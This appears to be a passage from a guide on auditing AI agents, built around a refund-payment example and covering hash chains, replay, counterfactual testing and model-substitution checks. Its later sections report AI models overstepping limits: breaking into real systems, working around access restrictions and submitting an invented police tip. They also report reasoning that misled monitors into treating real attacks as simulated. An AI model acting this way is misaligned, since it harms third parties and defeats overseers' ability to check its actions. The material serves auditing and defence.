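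| Effect | The payment service's confirmation of a $300 transfer; approval 77 marked as used |

The record shows that the gate applied its rule correctly and that only the customer said both lamps were broken. It doesn't show whether the agent requested $300 because of this statement or because the approval went up to $300. The difference matters because an agent that always requests the maximum would overpay honest customers too.

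In long runs, the software summarizes the context to make room, and the model then decides from the summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which rules and identifiers each summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the agent ignored a rule or no longer had it in its context.

Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in simulated logs and looked for the one time a certain policy check had run. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one.

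### Hash chains

An employee who caused a wrong payment might want to change the record afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If r(i) is the i-th record, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, stores with it the value

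h(i) = H( h(i − 1), i, r(i) )

The chain begins with a fixed value h(0). If someone changes r(5), the record no longer matches h(5). If they also recalculate h(5), the new value doesn't match the one used to calculate h(6). *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small program that recalculates the whole chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

Someone who can write to the entire log can change a record and recalculate every later value so that the chain is consistent again. The shop should therefore regularly send the latest value somewhere its own staff can't change it, for instance to its accountant. If it does this every evening, an employee can still rewrite records without leaving a trace, but only those added since the last value was sent.

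Bindschaedler and colleagues tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain linking the events was enough to reveal nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last event because there was no later event to check it against. Saving a combined fingerprint for every batch of 100 events made those changes detectable too. Someone can also keep two complete, consistent versions of a log and show them to different people. Only publishing the batch fingerprints, in this case on a blockchain, revealed that. These results follow from the design, so the test confirms that the software works but does not show how it would fare against a skilled attacker.

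The combined fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until only one is left. A customer who disputes a refund can use about seven hashes to check that their record belongs to a batch of 100, without seeing any other customer's record.

Recording an event in the complete system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30, by the same paper's estimate. *AuditWeave* (2026) handles about 44,600 events a second on a single processor core. At that speed, the delay is negligible next to a language model call, which often takes a tenth of a second or more. Full contexts need much more space than 512 bytes, but the shop can store each email once and refer to it by its hash.

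Customers' emails also contain personal data that the shop may have to delete. *aiAuthZ* erases the stored text but keeps its hash and the decision. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can replay the decision any more.

A hash chain doesn't show that a record was true when someone wrote it, or that every action has a record. If faulty software records $30 for a $300 payment, the chain protects the wrong figure. If the agent pays by a route that bypasses the recorder, the payment doesn't appear in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness, meaning a record of every action, from their goals. The shop can find both kinds of error by comparing its records with the payment service's list of transfers.

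The shop also has to decide what happens when recording fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that by default lets the agent continue, so that a recorder fault never stops the work. This is reasonable for an agent that drafts texts. For payments, the gate should save the proposed call and the verdict before any money moves, and block the payment if it can't. A record without a confirmed effect then shows the shop that something went wrong between the verdict and the transfer.

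### Replaying the decision

With a complete record, the shop can put the agent back in the same situation:

1. Restore the recorded context from just before the decision.
2. Let the same model version choose its next action with the recorded settings.
3. If it calls a tool, return the recorded result instead of running the tool.
4. Compare the final action with the recorded one, and repeat with new seeds.

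The real payment tool must stay disconnected, because a replay could otherwise send the money again.

Hosted models vary between runs even at temperature 0, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports an action-match rate, the share of replays that end in the recorded action, instead of claiming that a run is reproducible. Replays did match exactly on a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

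Suppose 36 of 40 replays of the refund decision request $300. The match rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 96%, so the payment was not a rare result. If only 2 of the 40 had matched, the payment might have been a rare result, but the record could also be missing part of the context, or the provider could have changed the model.

A replayed agent sometimes makes a call that the original run never made, so the record has no result to return. *NovaFabric*'s strictest replay mode ends with an error in that case. A tester could have another model invent a plausible result and continue, but the rest of the run would depend on that invented result. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats running a live model again as a new experiment, not a reproduction.

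### Changing one passage

Replay shows how often the agent repeats a decision but not why. Shah looks for causes by changing one part of a run and letting the agent continue from there. The tester can edit the context, replace a tool result, force a different action, switch to another model, or have the model make one decision again.

To test the customer's statement, the shop replaces "both lamps arrived broken" with "there was some damage" and leaves everything else as it was. Suppose 14 of 40 runs now request $300, compared with 36 of 40 for the original email. The estimated effect of the statement is

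36/40 − 14/40 = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

Its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.089

The 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, or 38 to 72 percentage points. The statement clearly made the $300 request more likely. However, the agent still requested the full amount in about a third of the runs without the statement, so the customer's exaggeration isn't the only problem. The shop could have the department head approve an exact amount after seeing the damage report, which would prevent the overpayment in both cases.

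Forty runs are enough for an effect this large. If both rates were near 50%, a difference of less than about 22 points could be chance. A tester who tests 20 different passages at the usual 5% significance level should also expect one to appear to matter by chance. If the agent is deterministic, the tester has to vary the wording instead of repeating runs.

Replacing a sentence with a neutral one of similar length is a fairer test than deleting it, because deletion can leave an odd email that the agent treats differently for that reason alone. A passage can also matter even if removing it changes nothing. If the customer makes the same claim in the delivery note, the agent can rely on either copy, so the tester has to remove both.

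The same method can help find the step where a run went wrong. The step that sends the payment often just carries out an earlier decision. But remaking an early decision also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to affect the outcome. Shah therefore chooses the latest step where remaking the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

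Shah tested this on artificial runs with known causes. In a run of three steps where the middle one decided the outcome, the method correctly identified that step. Another run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when the program repeated it. Repeating the earlier step also repeated the later one, so the failure rate fell from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 points. Repeating only the later step lowered it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, more than the 91-point drop from repeating both steps.

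The Shapley value, a method for dividing credit among contributors, removes this double counting. Forcing one step to be wrong raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the other step is left to vary, and from 30% to 100% if the other is already wrong. The Shapley value averages these increases of 21 and 70 points, which gives each step 45.5. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for an unrelated third one. The tests show that the program calculates correctly, but not how well it works on a real agent with a long context. The alternative is to ask a language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step, but on a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites, the best such judge was right about 14% of the time.

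### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it takes less effort than running 80 tests. But the written reasoning is not guaranteed to describe what led to the action.

During security exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake, Claude models broke into real companies' systems while often writing that everything was a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first report, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

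Investigators edited transcripts to test whether Claude Mythos 5 had committed to uploading a malicious software package because it believed it was in a simulation. They returned the model to the moment before it made that decision and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs either way. If belief in a simulation had been the main cause, the uploads should have become rarer. The model did abandon this route when a line in the tool output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet.

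Reminders of the task's limits also worked less well as the run went on. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing in the context, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started. The edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and they still contain the model's earlier harmful actions, which may encourage it to continue.

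The shop can test the explanations in the refund agent's written reasoning. If the agent wrote that it requested $300 because the approval allowed it, the shop can lower the approval's limit in a copy of the record and see whether the request changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of their records, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

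### Which model made the decision

All these tests assume that the provider ran the model named in the record. A provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model, an older version, or a compressed copy that stores each number with fewer digits.

Some checks need only the service's ordinary answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks a trivial question, such as for a random number between 1 and 100, and compares the frequency of each answer with its known frequency for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how unlikely each response would be from the advertised model, adjusts for differences in settings that affect all responses, and counts the responses that are still unusually unlikely.

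Testing a service in December this way doesn't show which model approved a refund in November. *DiFR* (2025) can check a stored answer if the provider used an agreed seed. The auditor runs the stated model on the stated input with the same seed and compares the tokens. Small rounding differences remain, but a different model soon produces different tokens. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per number from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). Recomputing the answer also tests the input, because any hidden text the provider added to the context would usually have changed the tokens. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, which providers of closed models don't give to customers.

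Providers could also supply evidence. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a fingerprint of the model's internal activity before learning what the auditor will check. This added at most 2.1% to the computing time in the paper's tests. A full cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would be stronger evidence, but producing one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as producing the answer.

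According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors usually see only what any user sees, and checks based on output alone are often unreliable against realistic model substitutions. If the shop uses a hosted model, its record shows which model it requested, and the shop therefore has to trust that the provider used that model. If the shop runs an open model itself, it can record a hash of the model's weights.

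### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection for those records. The requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed it days before. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

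An agent that selects job applicants counts as high-risk, but one that handles refunds probably doesn't. The shop may therefore have no duty to log under Article 12, but it still needs records to settle disputes. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all of this.

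Experts from industry, government and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 set out ten principles for managing agents, including auditability and a traceable identity for each agent. The principles are not legally binding.

### Noticing a failure

A complete record is of little use if nobody looks at it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact.

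On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip about seeing someone who matched the suspect's description. It had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

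The system that ran the test had logged the submission, but Anthropic did not find it in the logs until September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had also missed it because the notification went to a spam folder. They called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

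Searching old records can also miss attacks. When Anthropic looked for attacks on real systems in the summer of 2026, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it believed could have reached the internet. That search left out another set of tests that also had internet access, and one of them contained an attack from January. Anthropic found that attack in August, while it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

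A reviewer can also believe a misleading explanation. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the earlier attacks. They would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

The shop should therefore look for wrong payments by checking facts outside the agent's account. Reading a sample of records is a weak check when errors are rare. If 5 of 1,000 refunds in a month are wrong, an employee who reads 50 at random has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of them, and might not recognise it. A program that compares every refund with the courier's damage reports would flag the payment for the second lamp on the day the report arrived.
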